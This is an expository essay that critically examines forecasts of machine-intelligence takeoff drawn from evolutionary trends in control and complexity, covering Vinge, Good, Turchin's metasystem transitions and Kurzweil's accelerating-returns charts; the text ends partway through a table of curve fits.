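# Evolutionary trends in control and complexity as forecasts of machine intelligence takeoff

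## What is being forecast, and from what kind of trend

Life on Earth began with single cells. Animals with nervous systems came billions of years later, followed by language, writing, industry and computers, at intervals that look shorter and shorter. A number of scientists and futurists treat this history as evidence about artificial intelligence. They think some quantity (control, complexity or information processing, depending on the author) has been rising for about as long as life has existed, and that machine intelligence will continue the rise. From the shape of the past rise, they infer when machines will reach human ability, or how quickly machines will then go beyond it. The period from roughly human level to far beyond it is usually called takeoff.

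### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Histories of the idea tend to begin with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does at zero.

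The sentence is a thin foundation because it is second-hand, gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, writes that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity, which is more than Ulam's wording supports. Ulam also writes that von Neumann knew an enormous amount of history and projected it forward by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. By Ulam's account, this worked very well for the run-up to the Second World War. It then led von Neumann to wrongly expect another calamity almost immediately.

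I. J. Good, a British statistician, based his argument on a mechanism rather than on the history of life or any curve. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the argument to a 1959 text, but the version usually cited is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most authors date to 1965.

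*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), an essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, combines acceleration and mechanism. Vinge remarks that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. His best analogy is evolution, and he compares ways of solving problems by their speed. Natural selection is the slowest because it tests each variant by whether it lives or dies in the real world. Animals can adapt and invent, though Vinge concedes that they often do so no faster than natural selection. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection. Vinge argues that machines running the same simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower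 animals.

Vinge gives no calculation for the factor of thousands. Because of his concession about animals, the comparison includes only one very large step so far, the human one, which is little basis for extrapolating a trend.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Vinge's essay contains two forecasts, made on different grounds. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also expected the change to be faster than any previous technical revolution, based on the idea of an intellectual runaway and a comparison with evolution. The comparison doesn't help predict the date, and the hardware trend, even if it held until a machine matched a human, wouldn't show whether the next stage would take a week or a century.

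Good's mechanism likewise concerns speed, and his date was a separate judgement. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but that is not evidence against the mechanism.

The timing of takeoff (when it starts) and its speed (how long it lasts) are separate questions. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, and separately asked how soon it would follow human-level AI. According to a 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, he later classified takeoffs as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) or fast (minutes to days).

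Other authors choose different start and end points for takeoff, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The median in his simulations is about three years. Much of that time comes before what Bostrom calls takeoff, and Davidson's best guess for the step from human level to superintelligence is under a year. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes him, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be by far the fastest growth in history. The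 essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects, with reason, that people will take "slow" to mean that takeoff will happen later.

The timing and speed of takeoff are separate questions, but their answers can be correlated. In Davidson's model, if human-level AI is easy to build, then the distance from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% cannot be very large. AI developers would also start to cross that distance while the biggest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of it just by buying more chips. An early takeoff is therefore more likely to be a quick one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both timing and speed. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published a much simpler model and restricts it to timing, because it does not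 treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills.

### Control, complexity and information processing

Control here means one system steering another towards some state, as in cybernetics, the study of steering and feedback. A thermostat, for example, holds a room at twenty degrees. The bacterium *E. coli* has a gene whose protein keeps the genes for digesting lactose switched off until lactose is present. A port authority uses rules and signals to steer ships it does not own. AI-safety researchers also use the word for human oversight of AI, which is a different subject.

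Complexity is harder to define. A workable definition is the number of different kinds of parts in a thing and the number of ways they depend on one another. An animal's genes build muscle, nerve, blood and many other types of cell from one fertilised egg. A city has hundreds of occupations, while a band of foragers has only a few. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and large processors now have tens of billions.

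Information processing means taking in signals, storing or combining them, and producing an output that depends on the result. A cell does this when it reads a stretch of DNA and makes the matching protein. A tax office does it with census records, and a computer does it with anything that can be written as numbers.

Control, information processing and complexity can occur separately. A thermostat controls a room's temperature but has hardly any complexity. A pocket calculator processes information but controls nothing, and a coral reef is immensely complex although no part of it controls the whole. Evidence that one of these quantities has risen is therefore not by itself evidence about the others, and none of them is the same as intelligence.

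### Three laws of growth

Suppose an author has chosen a quantity, x, and found that it has been rising. How x changes next depends on the law behind the rise, and three laws come up often.

Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = rx. The quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. It eventually exceeds any given size, but it is finite at every date.

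Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate is kx, which rises as x rises. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = 1/x₀ − kt, where x₀ is the starting value. So 1/x falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t* = 1/(kx₀). Taking reciprocals gives x = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/k. As t approaches t*, x goes to infinity, so t* is called a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the finite time before t*.

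Logistic growth follows dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, then slows as x approaches K.

The three curves can look alike when all start at x = 1 with growth of 1% a year. The hyperbolic curve then has k = 0.01 and reaches a singularity in year 100. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 5 and r = 0.0125, so that its first year matches the others.

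| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10.0 | 2.18 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.31 |
| 300 | 20.1 | no value | 4.57 |

After ten years the three curves differ by less than 1%, and after twenty by about 3%. An observer in year 20 whose measurements were off by 5% could not tell which curve the growth was following. By year 100, one curve has gone to infinity and another is nearly halfway to its ceiling.

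The laws also differ in whether they imply a date. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite time t*, as in Heinz von Foerster's well-known equation for world population. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail by t*, and a forecaster needs some further reason to expect machine intelligence then. An exponential curve has no special point, and the bend that people see in its graph moves when they rescale the axes. Getting a date from an exponential therefore requires a threshold, and the date is no more reliable than the threshold.

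Vinge's milestone was hardware as powerful as the human brain, and he reports that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how far away it was. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the shortfall could be as much as a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every eighteen months, closing the gap takes 15 years in the first case and 50 in the second, so the same trend gives either 2007 or 2042. Vinge thought that in the second case the trend might not last long enough, because engineers would fail to automate the design of increasingly complicated chips and hardware improvement would begin to level off. He describes this logistic future as both a golden age and an end of progress.

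Good's mechanism does not imply a particular growth law either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to cover cases where intelligence explodes, cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. If x is the ability of the machines that do the research, progress proportional to x gives an exponential, progress proportional to x² gives a hyperbola, and improvements that get harder to find can give something like a logistic curve.

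Present-day forecasts have the same difficulty. The AI Futures Model is based partly on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and one of its parameters determines whether that length grows faster than exponentially. According to METR, changing this parameter could move the model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### Four steps from a trend to a forecast

Whatever their subject matter, arguments of this family have the same form:

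1. Choose a measure.
2. Find a pattern in its past values.
3. Suppose that the pattern continues.
4. Suppose that machine intelligence is what continues it.

Forecasts can use many different measures. Eden lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, the output of goods and services, and energy flow per unit of mass. Other authors count milestones, such as the first vertebrates or the first primates, and look at the gaps between them. Ray Kurzweil's chart is the best-known example. Milestone counts are less objective than dollar counts because the author chooses which events to include. Critics of the milestone curves argue that people remember recent events in more detail than old ones, and that this alone could produce the acceleration.

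The debate about the pattern is mainly among biologists. They ask whether life as a whole has become more complex. If the most complex organisms have become more so, they also ask whether the trend was driven, meaning that something pushed organisms toward complexity, or passive, meaning that they merely spread out from a simple beginning.

Analysts raise several objections to assuming that past trends will continue. Some accept the acceleration but think it is the lower half of an S-curve. Others point to a selection effect. Observers can only look back on a history that produced them, so past transitions may have been far less likely than they look, and the next one may be too. It is also hard to decide which stretch of the past to extend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives the example of the nineteenth century, when technology advanced much faster than in the eighteenth. A forecaster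 who extended the eighteenth-century trend and did not foresee the industrial revolution would have been wrong.

The last step gets the least attention, and a curve seems to help least there. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who works with the energy measure, accepts that change accelerates and even that superintelligence is coming. But Chaisson sees no reason to call it a break with the past, or a bigger event than earlier increases in complexity. Vinge, who did expect a break, listed four ways to get there: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between humans and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. A perfect curve of rising intelligence would fit all four, so choosing among them requires looking at what drives each one, which is where some writers say forecasts should start.

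## The view that evolution adds levels of control

The physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin thought that one kind of event, repeated many times, drives the whole history of life and culture. In this event, which he called a metasystem transition, several similar systems come under the control of a new one, and together they form a larger system with an ability that none of its parts had. According to Principia Cybernetica, a project he later helped to found, he developed the idea in Russia in the 1960s. He published it in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977).

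### How a new level forms

In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the book's third chapter, Turchin uses the word metasystem for a group of similar systems together with a new part that controls them. A metasystem forms when a system multiplies and trial and error produces a part that controls the copies. The copies usually specialise. A cell that lives alone has to do everything for itself, but a cell in an animal can become a muscle cell or a nerve cell and lose the abilities that other cells now supply.

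Turchin cares most about the change in behaviour. Before the transition, the system's highest activity happens at random or follows a fixed rule. Afterwards something varies that activity, and the varying is itself a new activity. He writes each transition as an equation of the form "control of a = b". Starting from a living cell whose parts drift about at random, he gets six of them:

| Formula | What changes |
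|---|---|
| Control of position = movement | Cilia and flagella move parts of the cell that used to lie wherever chance put them |
| Control of movement = irritability | The cell moves in response to its surroundings |
| Control of irritability = complex reflex | A nerve net stands between stimulus and muscle, so the response also depends on the animal's internal state |
| Control of reflexes = associating | Experience changes which stimulus leads to which response |
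| Control of associating = thinking | A person can connect things that never occurred together |
| Control of thinking = culture | Language and custom shape how people think |

Turchin's chain omits the origin of multicellular animals, which most biologists would rank among the most important transitions in evolution. He agrees that it is a metasystem transition, but he thinks it changed only the structure of organisms, since single cells can already respond to a stimulus. His chain is therefore a history of behaviour, and mostly of nervous systems, rather than of life as a whole.

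He adds what he calls the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. Turchin thinks a rudimentary controller appears while there are still few As, and that they multiply only afterwards, because the controller makes extra copies useful. In one of his examples, the human brain, the penultimate level is the tissue that stores associations, which he takes to be the cerebral cortex. Once our ancestors had some ability to control their associations, a bigger store was useful, and the cortex expanded.

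The law would be useful to a forecaster because, if it holds, rapid growth at one level means that the next level has already begun to form. But Turchin supports it with a few examples and an argument about how trial and error must work, not with a survey of cases.

### From reflexes to learning, and from learning to thought

The step from reflexes to associations shows how the scheme works. A dog with only inborn reflexes would salivate (R) at food (S₁) but not at a whistle (S₂), however often the whistle came with a meal, because its links between stimulus and response would be fixed for life.

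An added component can change the links. The dog hears the whistle whenever it gets food, and its brain comes to treat the two as parts of one situation, U. Food leads to U, which leads to salivation. The whistle now leads to U as well, so the whistle alone makes the dog salivate. This is Ivan Pavlov's conditioned reflex. The dog still responds to stimuli, but a new activity, forming links, now controls which ones. Turchin calls this activity associating.

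Turchin argues that because the two stimuli end in the same response, the processes they start must meet somewhere. U names the state in which they meet, and he insists it is not a guess about brain anatomy. But the processes need not meet before the salivation itself, so the diagram is weaker evidence of what the dog represents than Turchin suggests. Merging food and whistle also saves effort, because an animal can keep track of one thing instead of two that always occur together. Turchin says inborn connections cover regularities that hold everywhere, such as the continuity of visual images, while learned ones cover those found only in the animal's own surroundings.

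Thinking arises in the same way, at the next level of control. A dog can learn to drag a bench to a fence, climb onto the bench and jump over the fence. If someone puts the bench by the fence, the dog will use it at once. But without training it won't fetch the bench itself, because it cannot imagine the bench at the fence as a goal.

Turchin also gives a schematic version. An animal in situation A wants to reach Z. It knows that A leads to B, C or D, that D leads to G, H, I or J, and that I leads to B, C or Z. No single step goes from A to Z, so the animal does nothing or flounders. A person tries out steps in imagination, gives up on A → B → E and A → B → F, and eventually combines steps learned from experience into the chain A → D → I → Z.

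Research on simple organisms makes the sequence of lower levels look less regular. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) mentions reports of associative learning in sea anemones, which have a nerve net but no brain. The single-celled *Stentor* has no nerves, yet it habituates, meaning that it responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. Turchin puts the control of reflexes after the nerve net, but *Stentor* adjusts its reflexes to experience without one, which conflicts with his order even if his levels are read as abilities rather than organs.

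### From culture to the global brain

Language lets people build models outside their heads. In one of Turchin's illustrations, a scout watching a cave bends a finger for each enemy who goes in and straightens one for each who comes out, so he knows how many are inside even when too many have passed for him to keep in mind. Turchin explains the speed of human history much as Vinge does, by saying that trial and error can now work on ideas instead of genes. He describes society as a single "super-being", with language as its nervous system.

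In the book's last chapter, Turchin puts science at the top of the hierarchy. He reports that the number of scientific articles was doubling every 12 to 15 years, and that population, production and science were growing at rates in the ratio 1:2:4. He expects machines to take over whatever work people understand well enough to formalise, and eventually to set up experiments on their own. People would move to the work that was still creative, and the boundary between formalised and creative work would keep rising.

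Turchin seems to assume there will always be a higher level for people to move to. Part of the reason is that he counts an action as creative only if it goes beyond the existing system of control. Anything a computer does by established rules is therefore uncreative, however good the result. This definition leaves open whether a machine could find new rules.

He imagines the next level as a union of people. He has no doubt that human nervous systems will exchange information directly, "perhaps not too far in the future", and expects a higher system of control to form over the joined network. He gives no date and wonders whether our descendants will want this.

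Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn turned this into a forecast in Principia Cybernetica's *The Future of Humanity*, which they wrote in 1992 and revised in 1999. They criticise futurists who extend trends without any theory. They write that measures of progress seem to be growing at least exponentially and perhaps hyperbolically, and since neither can continue for ever, the process must change. They use metasystem transition theory to predict what it will become. They argue that thinking is now multiplying explosively, so by the law of branching growth a level above thinking should be forming. They expect a "global brain", a superhuman intelligence at the level of society as a whole.

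This inference works only if the law is taken in a strong form, in which things multiply explosively only when a controller is forming above them. But bacteria in a fresh dish multiply explosively without one. Heylighen and Joslyn would therefore need evidence other than the growth of thinking to show that a controller is forming.

Heylighen was more cautious about society in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995), where he and Campbell argue that similar systems tend to compete at a loss to the group. Shared controls can help them cooperate, as they did for the cells of multicellular organisms. But people still compete with those they cooperate with, so human societies remain weakly integrated. Heylighen and Campbell expect the path to global integration to be long and difficult.

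### Attempts to add a timetable

In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, Last (2015) thinks each human transition combined a new source of energy with a new medium of information for organising its use. Hunters had language, agricultural states had writing, and industrial nations had the printing press. Each combination also supported a larger social unit. Great ape groups have at most about 50 members, bands and tribes typically had 100 to 250, and the largest agricultural empires had tens of millions. The internet and renewable energy could be the fourth pair, which Last thinks would bring control to a global level.

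Last's transitions also get faster. The hunting transition took hundreds of thousands of years or more, the agricultural one took thousands, and the industrial one has been going on for centuries. If the trend continued, the next transition would take decades. But this forecast is based on only three durations, and each depends on when one says the transition began.

The medium and the energy source it is paired with can also arrive far apart in time. Printing in East Asia dates to 713 and movable type to 1041, according to Last, centuries before any country industrialised. Farming began around 9000 BCE, more than five thousand years before the first writing. If the medium can come that long before or after the energy source, the arrival of the internet is little help in dating a transition.

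In *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*, Leonid and Anton Grinin (2016) divide the history of technology into agrarian, industrial and cybernetic revolutions, the last of which began in the 1950s. They expect its final phase to begin in the 2030s or 2040s, when systems that regulate themselves without direct human intervention become widespread. They expect this phase to start in medicine, which would then merge with 3D printing, robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology. Artificial organs and brain–computer interfaces would make people more like cyborgs, which the Grinins find somewhat alarming.

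The Grinins expect dramatic changes, but they see them as the ordinary result of earlier technology and do not forecast a takeoff. They think Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity lacks sufficient scientific grounding.

The source of the 2030s and 2040s dates is less clear. The Grinins say they base their forecast on the whole previous development of technology. An appendix connects the Cybernetic Revolution with the sixth Kondratieff wave, the next in a proposed series of economic cycles of about 50 years each. The dates probably come largely from this cycle, since a trend towards self-regulation could not produce them alone. Economists disagree about whether such waves exist.

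*Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, an article that uses the same theory, shows the difficulty more clearly. It defines self-regulation as a system's ability to stay stable and keep its basic parameters in a changing environment. That covers a warm-blooded animal keeping its temperature steady, but also a star, which keeps its size as long as its energy production balances its losses. A trend that starts with stars is too broad to show whether the mature phase will begin in the 2030s or the 2130s. The article puts that start "between the 2020s and 2030s", about a decade earlier than the book does.

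### What biologists count as a transition

Last treats "metasystem" and "major transition" as two names for the same thing, but the biologists who made "major transition" famous used a different test. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for changes in how organisms store and pass on information, and in what reproduces as a unit. In Barron and colleagues' summary, separate genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells gave rise to cells with a nucleus, and single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, with language as the final transition. Szathmáry's 2015 revision of the theory kept both information and individuality.

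Chromosomes show how the biologists' transitions differ from Turchin's. Genes on the same chromosome replicate together, which reduces conflict between them, and complementary genes end up in the same offspring. This does not require a new part X to steer the genes, so evidence for the biologists' transitions is not necessarily evidence that control has increased.

Barron and colleagues apply this view to nervous systems. They compare animals by how information moves through the nervous system rather than by lists of impressive abilities, which they think tend to favour whatever makes humans special. A hydra's nerve net has no centre, and its parts react locally. A flatworm has a brain that collects signals from the senses and sends out commands, and the signals flow mostly in one direction. In insects the signals also loop back to earlier stages, so they can persist, and the animal can relate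 events that happen at different times. Vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses run several such loops in parallel. Humans can also represent and rearrange the flow itself, an ability Barron and colleagues call reflection.

Turchin's mechanism is trial and error, but he sometimes writes as if evolution had a plan ("Nature's next task is to control it"). Barron and colleagues avoid this by suggesting that each change at first only made an existing job more efficient. A looped network, for instance, can use the same neurons repeatedly where a one-way network would need extra layers, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. They think new abilities came later, but admit that their explanation is speculative because brains don't fossilise.

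They call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each transition depends on earlier ones but doesn't make an animal better in general. A nematode worm survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and honeybees find their way around after a few short flights. If the transitions came from the energy demands of particular ways of life, evolution has no general tendency towards more control that a forecaster could extrapolate.

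The scheme also doesn't measure how close machines are to humans. Barron and colleagues point out that ordinary stored-program computers have reflection, because a program can modify its own code. By that standard, computers reached the human type of architecture around 1950, when they could do little besides arithmetic.

### Would AI be a further transition?

On Turchin's definition, a machine that thinks better than any human is a new level only if it brings many thinkers under its control. A company that coordinates thousands of AI systems might also qualify, with people in the position of X, and so might a network of human brains. The theory allows all of these, although they would be very different for the people involved. Turchin preferred the union of people because he thought a society that suppressed individual creativity would decay. That is a reason to hope for the union, and perhaps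 to expect the alternatives to fail eventually, but it doesn't make the union likely to come first.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks when a person and an AI device would evolve as one individual, as the two ancestors of the complex cell came to do. Pairs of humans and devices would have to differ from one another, the differences would have to affect how many offspring they leave, and the offspring pairs would have to resemble their parents. Humans already meet these conditions by themselves. AI devices don't reproduce, but Rainey thinks a simple rule would be enough. Everyone would carry a device that learns from its owner, and parents would copy the contents of their devices to a new device for each child.

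He calls such a rule a scaffold, meaning an outside arrangement that makes a collective reproduce as a unit before it can do so unaided. Two of his colleagues tested the principle on bacteria. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent cells. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells and used each to start two new ones. When they picked at random, the green cells, which grow faster, had taken over by the end of 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an even mixture, both colours survived because selection between wells had overcome selection within them.

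So a scaffold can hold a partnership together, but Rainey relies on mathematical models for the further claim that the partners would evolve ways of staying together without it. If each round is a human generation of 25 to 30 years, 35 rounds would take about 900 to 1,050 years. Rainey expects people and AI to become dependent on each other quickly because an AI device, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds at once. That could change habits within a few years, but natural selection on the pairs could still act only as fast as people have children.

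Inheritance is a bigger problem. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as a unit if babies got their microbes only from their mothers and no others arrived later. The same condition should apply to AI, but the industry doesn't meet it. Most people use models that a few companies run on their own servers and replace for all users at once, so a child would inherit its parents' settings and chat history but get the model from a company. Rainey's rule could still work for personal data, but then the human's partner in the new individual would be that data, which is much less than an AI.

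Rainey's test also counts against Turchin's super-being. Human societies grow, split and replace one another, but unlike beehives, they don't produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey imagines a state that sorts people into groups, forbids them to move or marry outside, and makes successful groups divide. He thinks even this arrangement would last only as long as somebody enforced it, because individuals would gain by defecting. Turchin could reply that his levels require only control, which a society can exercise without reproducing. But then he couldn't use the biologists' explanation of how a new level becomes stable.

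Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also sees AI as a transition by merger. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats symbiosis, in which separate things come to depend on one another and form a larger whole, as a main source of complexity in evolution, and he sees humans and AI as a continuation of it. Dependence of this kind is easier to find than Rainey's evolutionary individual. A modern city, for example, depends on its power grid, but the two don't reproduce as a unit.

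### An order without a clock

Even if Turchin is right about the levels, we can't tell from their order when the next one will come. His chapter on tools, *From Step to Step*, dates several transitions. Composite tools such as stone-tipped spears appeared about 40,000 years ago, farming about 7,000 years ago, bronze in the fourth millennium BC, engines in the eighteenth century and automation in the 1950s. The gaps are roughly 33,000, 1,500, 5,000 and 200 years, so they don't shrink steadily. If the age of metal begins with iron instead, around 1300 BC, the gaps are 33,000, 3,700, 3,000 and 200 years, and they shrink every time. Turchin does consider iron the decisive metal, but a forecast shouldn't depend on that choice.

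Turchin's "stairway effect" comes closest to an account of takeoff speed. A small child at the bottom of a giant staircase can't climb it, but once the child is tall enough to reach the second step, all the others are within reach too. Similarly, people who can make a tool for working on stone can make a tool for improving that tool, and so on without limit. I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines has the same form. But the effect shows only that improvement can continue and doesn't show how fast it will be. In Turchin's own example, the progression from the first tools for making tools to modern industry took tens of thousands of years.

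This is not a problem for the theory's defenders, because they never claimed to predict when transitions would happen. Turchin compares the plan of evolution to other probabilistic laws of nature. It rules some things out without prescribing exactly what will happen. The *Cybernetic Manifesto*, a later statement of the theory, goes further. As quoted in the ISSS entry *Metasystem Transition (Turchin)*, it says that a transition "cannot be solely directed by the internal structure or logic of a system" and needs outside causes. If so, even complete knowledge of today's AI systems would not be enough to predict when the next level will arise. This position is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that we can use the history of control to predict when takeoff will start or how long it will last.

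The way the theory counts levels is harder to defend. Turchin includes spears with stone points, farming, smelting, engines and automation. A web page called *Metasystem transition* adds the stored computer program, and then the programming language Fortran, because a translator now controls the program that controls the hardware. One can find a transition in almost any decade of the twentieth century with a criterion this broad. Yet Turchin is strict about ants, and dismisses the anthill as "a blind alley" because ants don't share models of the world. He does so even though he grants that an anthill is a metasystem and may even be called a single organism.

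Turchin answers that transitions differ in scale. A transition in the part that controls the whole system changes everything, while one "in the provinces" may matter very little, so Fortran and human thought can both be transitions without being equally important. This distinction is sensible and works well for an animal with a brain, but less well for a civilisation, where it is hard to say which part controls the whole. Turchin assigned that role to science, and Heylighen and Joslyn assigned it to a global brain that did not yet exist.

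## The view that change accelerates along one curve towards a date

Turchin's theory puts the levels of control in order but doesn't date the next one. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and what he calls the Singularity, when people merge with far more powerful machine intelligence, to come around 2045. He connects both dates to a law that he thinks has held since evolution began. Others have since found a formula, which Kurzweil didn't use, that fits the same history and goes to infinity around 2029.

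### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, as stated in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, holds that each stage of evolution produces more capable methods, which are used to create the next stage, so the next stage takes less time. Kurzweil gives the example of computers, which engineers first designed with pencil and paper and built with screwdrivers and wire. Now a designer chooses some high-level parameters, and computers work out twelve levels of intermediate design.

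In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) applies the law to the whole history of the universe. In his first four epochs, chemistry made DNA possible, evolution guided by DNA produced brains, and brains invented technology. He forecasts two more, in which human intelligence merges with technology and the result then spreads through the universe. He writes that the most advanced mammals gained about one cubic inch of brain matter every hundred thousand years in the third epoch, while the capacity of computers was doubling roughly every year in the fourth. He grants that neither brain size nor computing capacity determines intelligence by itself.

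The law gives a reason for the acceleration as well as describing it. Kurzweil adds that a technology attracts more investment as it becomes more cost-effective. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year. He also argues that machines will take over the inventing, in reply to people who think that change must slow down once it is too fast for humans to follow.

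But better tools shorten the next stage only if they speed up the work more than the stage's added difficulty slows it down. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee this, so Kurzweil needs evidence that stages have become shorter.

### The "Countdown to Singularity" charts

Kurzweil presents this evidence in a series of charts. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The origin of life, at the top left, came two billion years before the next event, the first complex cells. The personal computer, at the bottom right, came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

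Kurzweil chose the events on the first chart himself. To show that the line doesn't depend on his choice, he also plots fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points then form a thicker band with the same slope. There is a separate dispute about whether the slope results from the way people make such lists.

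The physicist Theodore Modis reduced thirteen of the lists to 28 clusters of events, which he called canonical milestones. They start with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil leaves out, and go on to the Milky Way, life on Earth, the first mammals, stone tools, farming and the industrial revolution. The last one covers the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Some milestones combine very different events, such as the one about 50 years before 2000, which includes the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

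Both axes of these charts measure time, although Kurzweil says the charts show growth in order and complexity. Each milestone counts as one event, however much order or complexity it added, so the charts can show that the listed events come faster but not that complexity grew by any particular amount.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil didn't get either date from the milestone charts. His forecast for 2029 is that a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that people won't be able to tell its written conversation from a human's. He expected supercomputers to have enough power to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to have it by about 2020. He thought brain scanning would provide the software by the mid-2020s. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recalls that he first published the 2029 date in 1999, which was before Modis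 published his milestones in 2002.

The date of 2045 comes from the price of computation. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, chose it as the year in which the machine intelligence created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. All human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
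2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new computers will therefore supply about 10²⁶, as much as all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. The same spending will then supply 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

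Kurzweil says the early 2030s won't be the Singularity because the expansion of intelligence won't yet be profound enough. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the threshold should be a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Adding the equivalent of all human brains every year would already be a very large change, and using that threshold would make the forecast date more than ten years earlier on the same trend. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil argues that software will improve quickly but doesn't show that it will be ready when the hardware is.

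The billionfold increase from the early 2030s to 2045 would take about thirty doublings in fourteen years, or one every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year and expected it to keep getting shorter. In 2024 he put it at sixteen months, and said that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, which is the same pace. Thirty doublings at that pace take forty years, which would move the billionfold threshold to the 2070s.

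Kurzweil nevertheless keeps both dates in the 2024 book and says the world is on schedule. He now says that by 2045 people will have extended their minds many millions of times over by connecting their brains to computers. He also narrows the law to say that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The chart in his introduction shows how much computation a dollar bought from 1939 to 2023, and he says the trend goes back to at least the 1880s.

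The milestones therefore support Kurzweil's general claim that acceleration is very old, but his dates, including 2045, don't depend on them.

### From gaps to rates

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made the milestones easier to analyse by converting the gaps between them into a rate, the number of milestones per year. The rate is one divided by the gap in years. For example, Modis puts the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and modern physics 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year.

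Panov presented this method in Moscow in 2003 with his own list of what he called biospheric revolutions, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, applied the method to both lists. He fitted each list with a curve of the form y = C/(t* − t)^β, where y is the milestone rate, t is the year and t* is the year in which y becomes infinite.

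| | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
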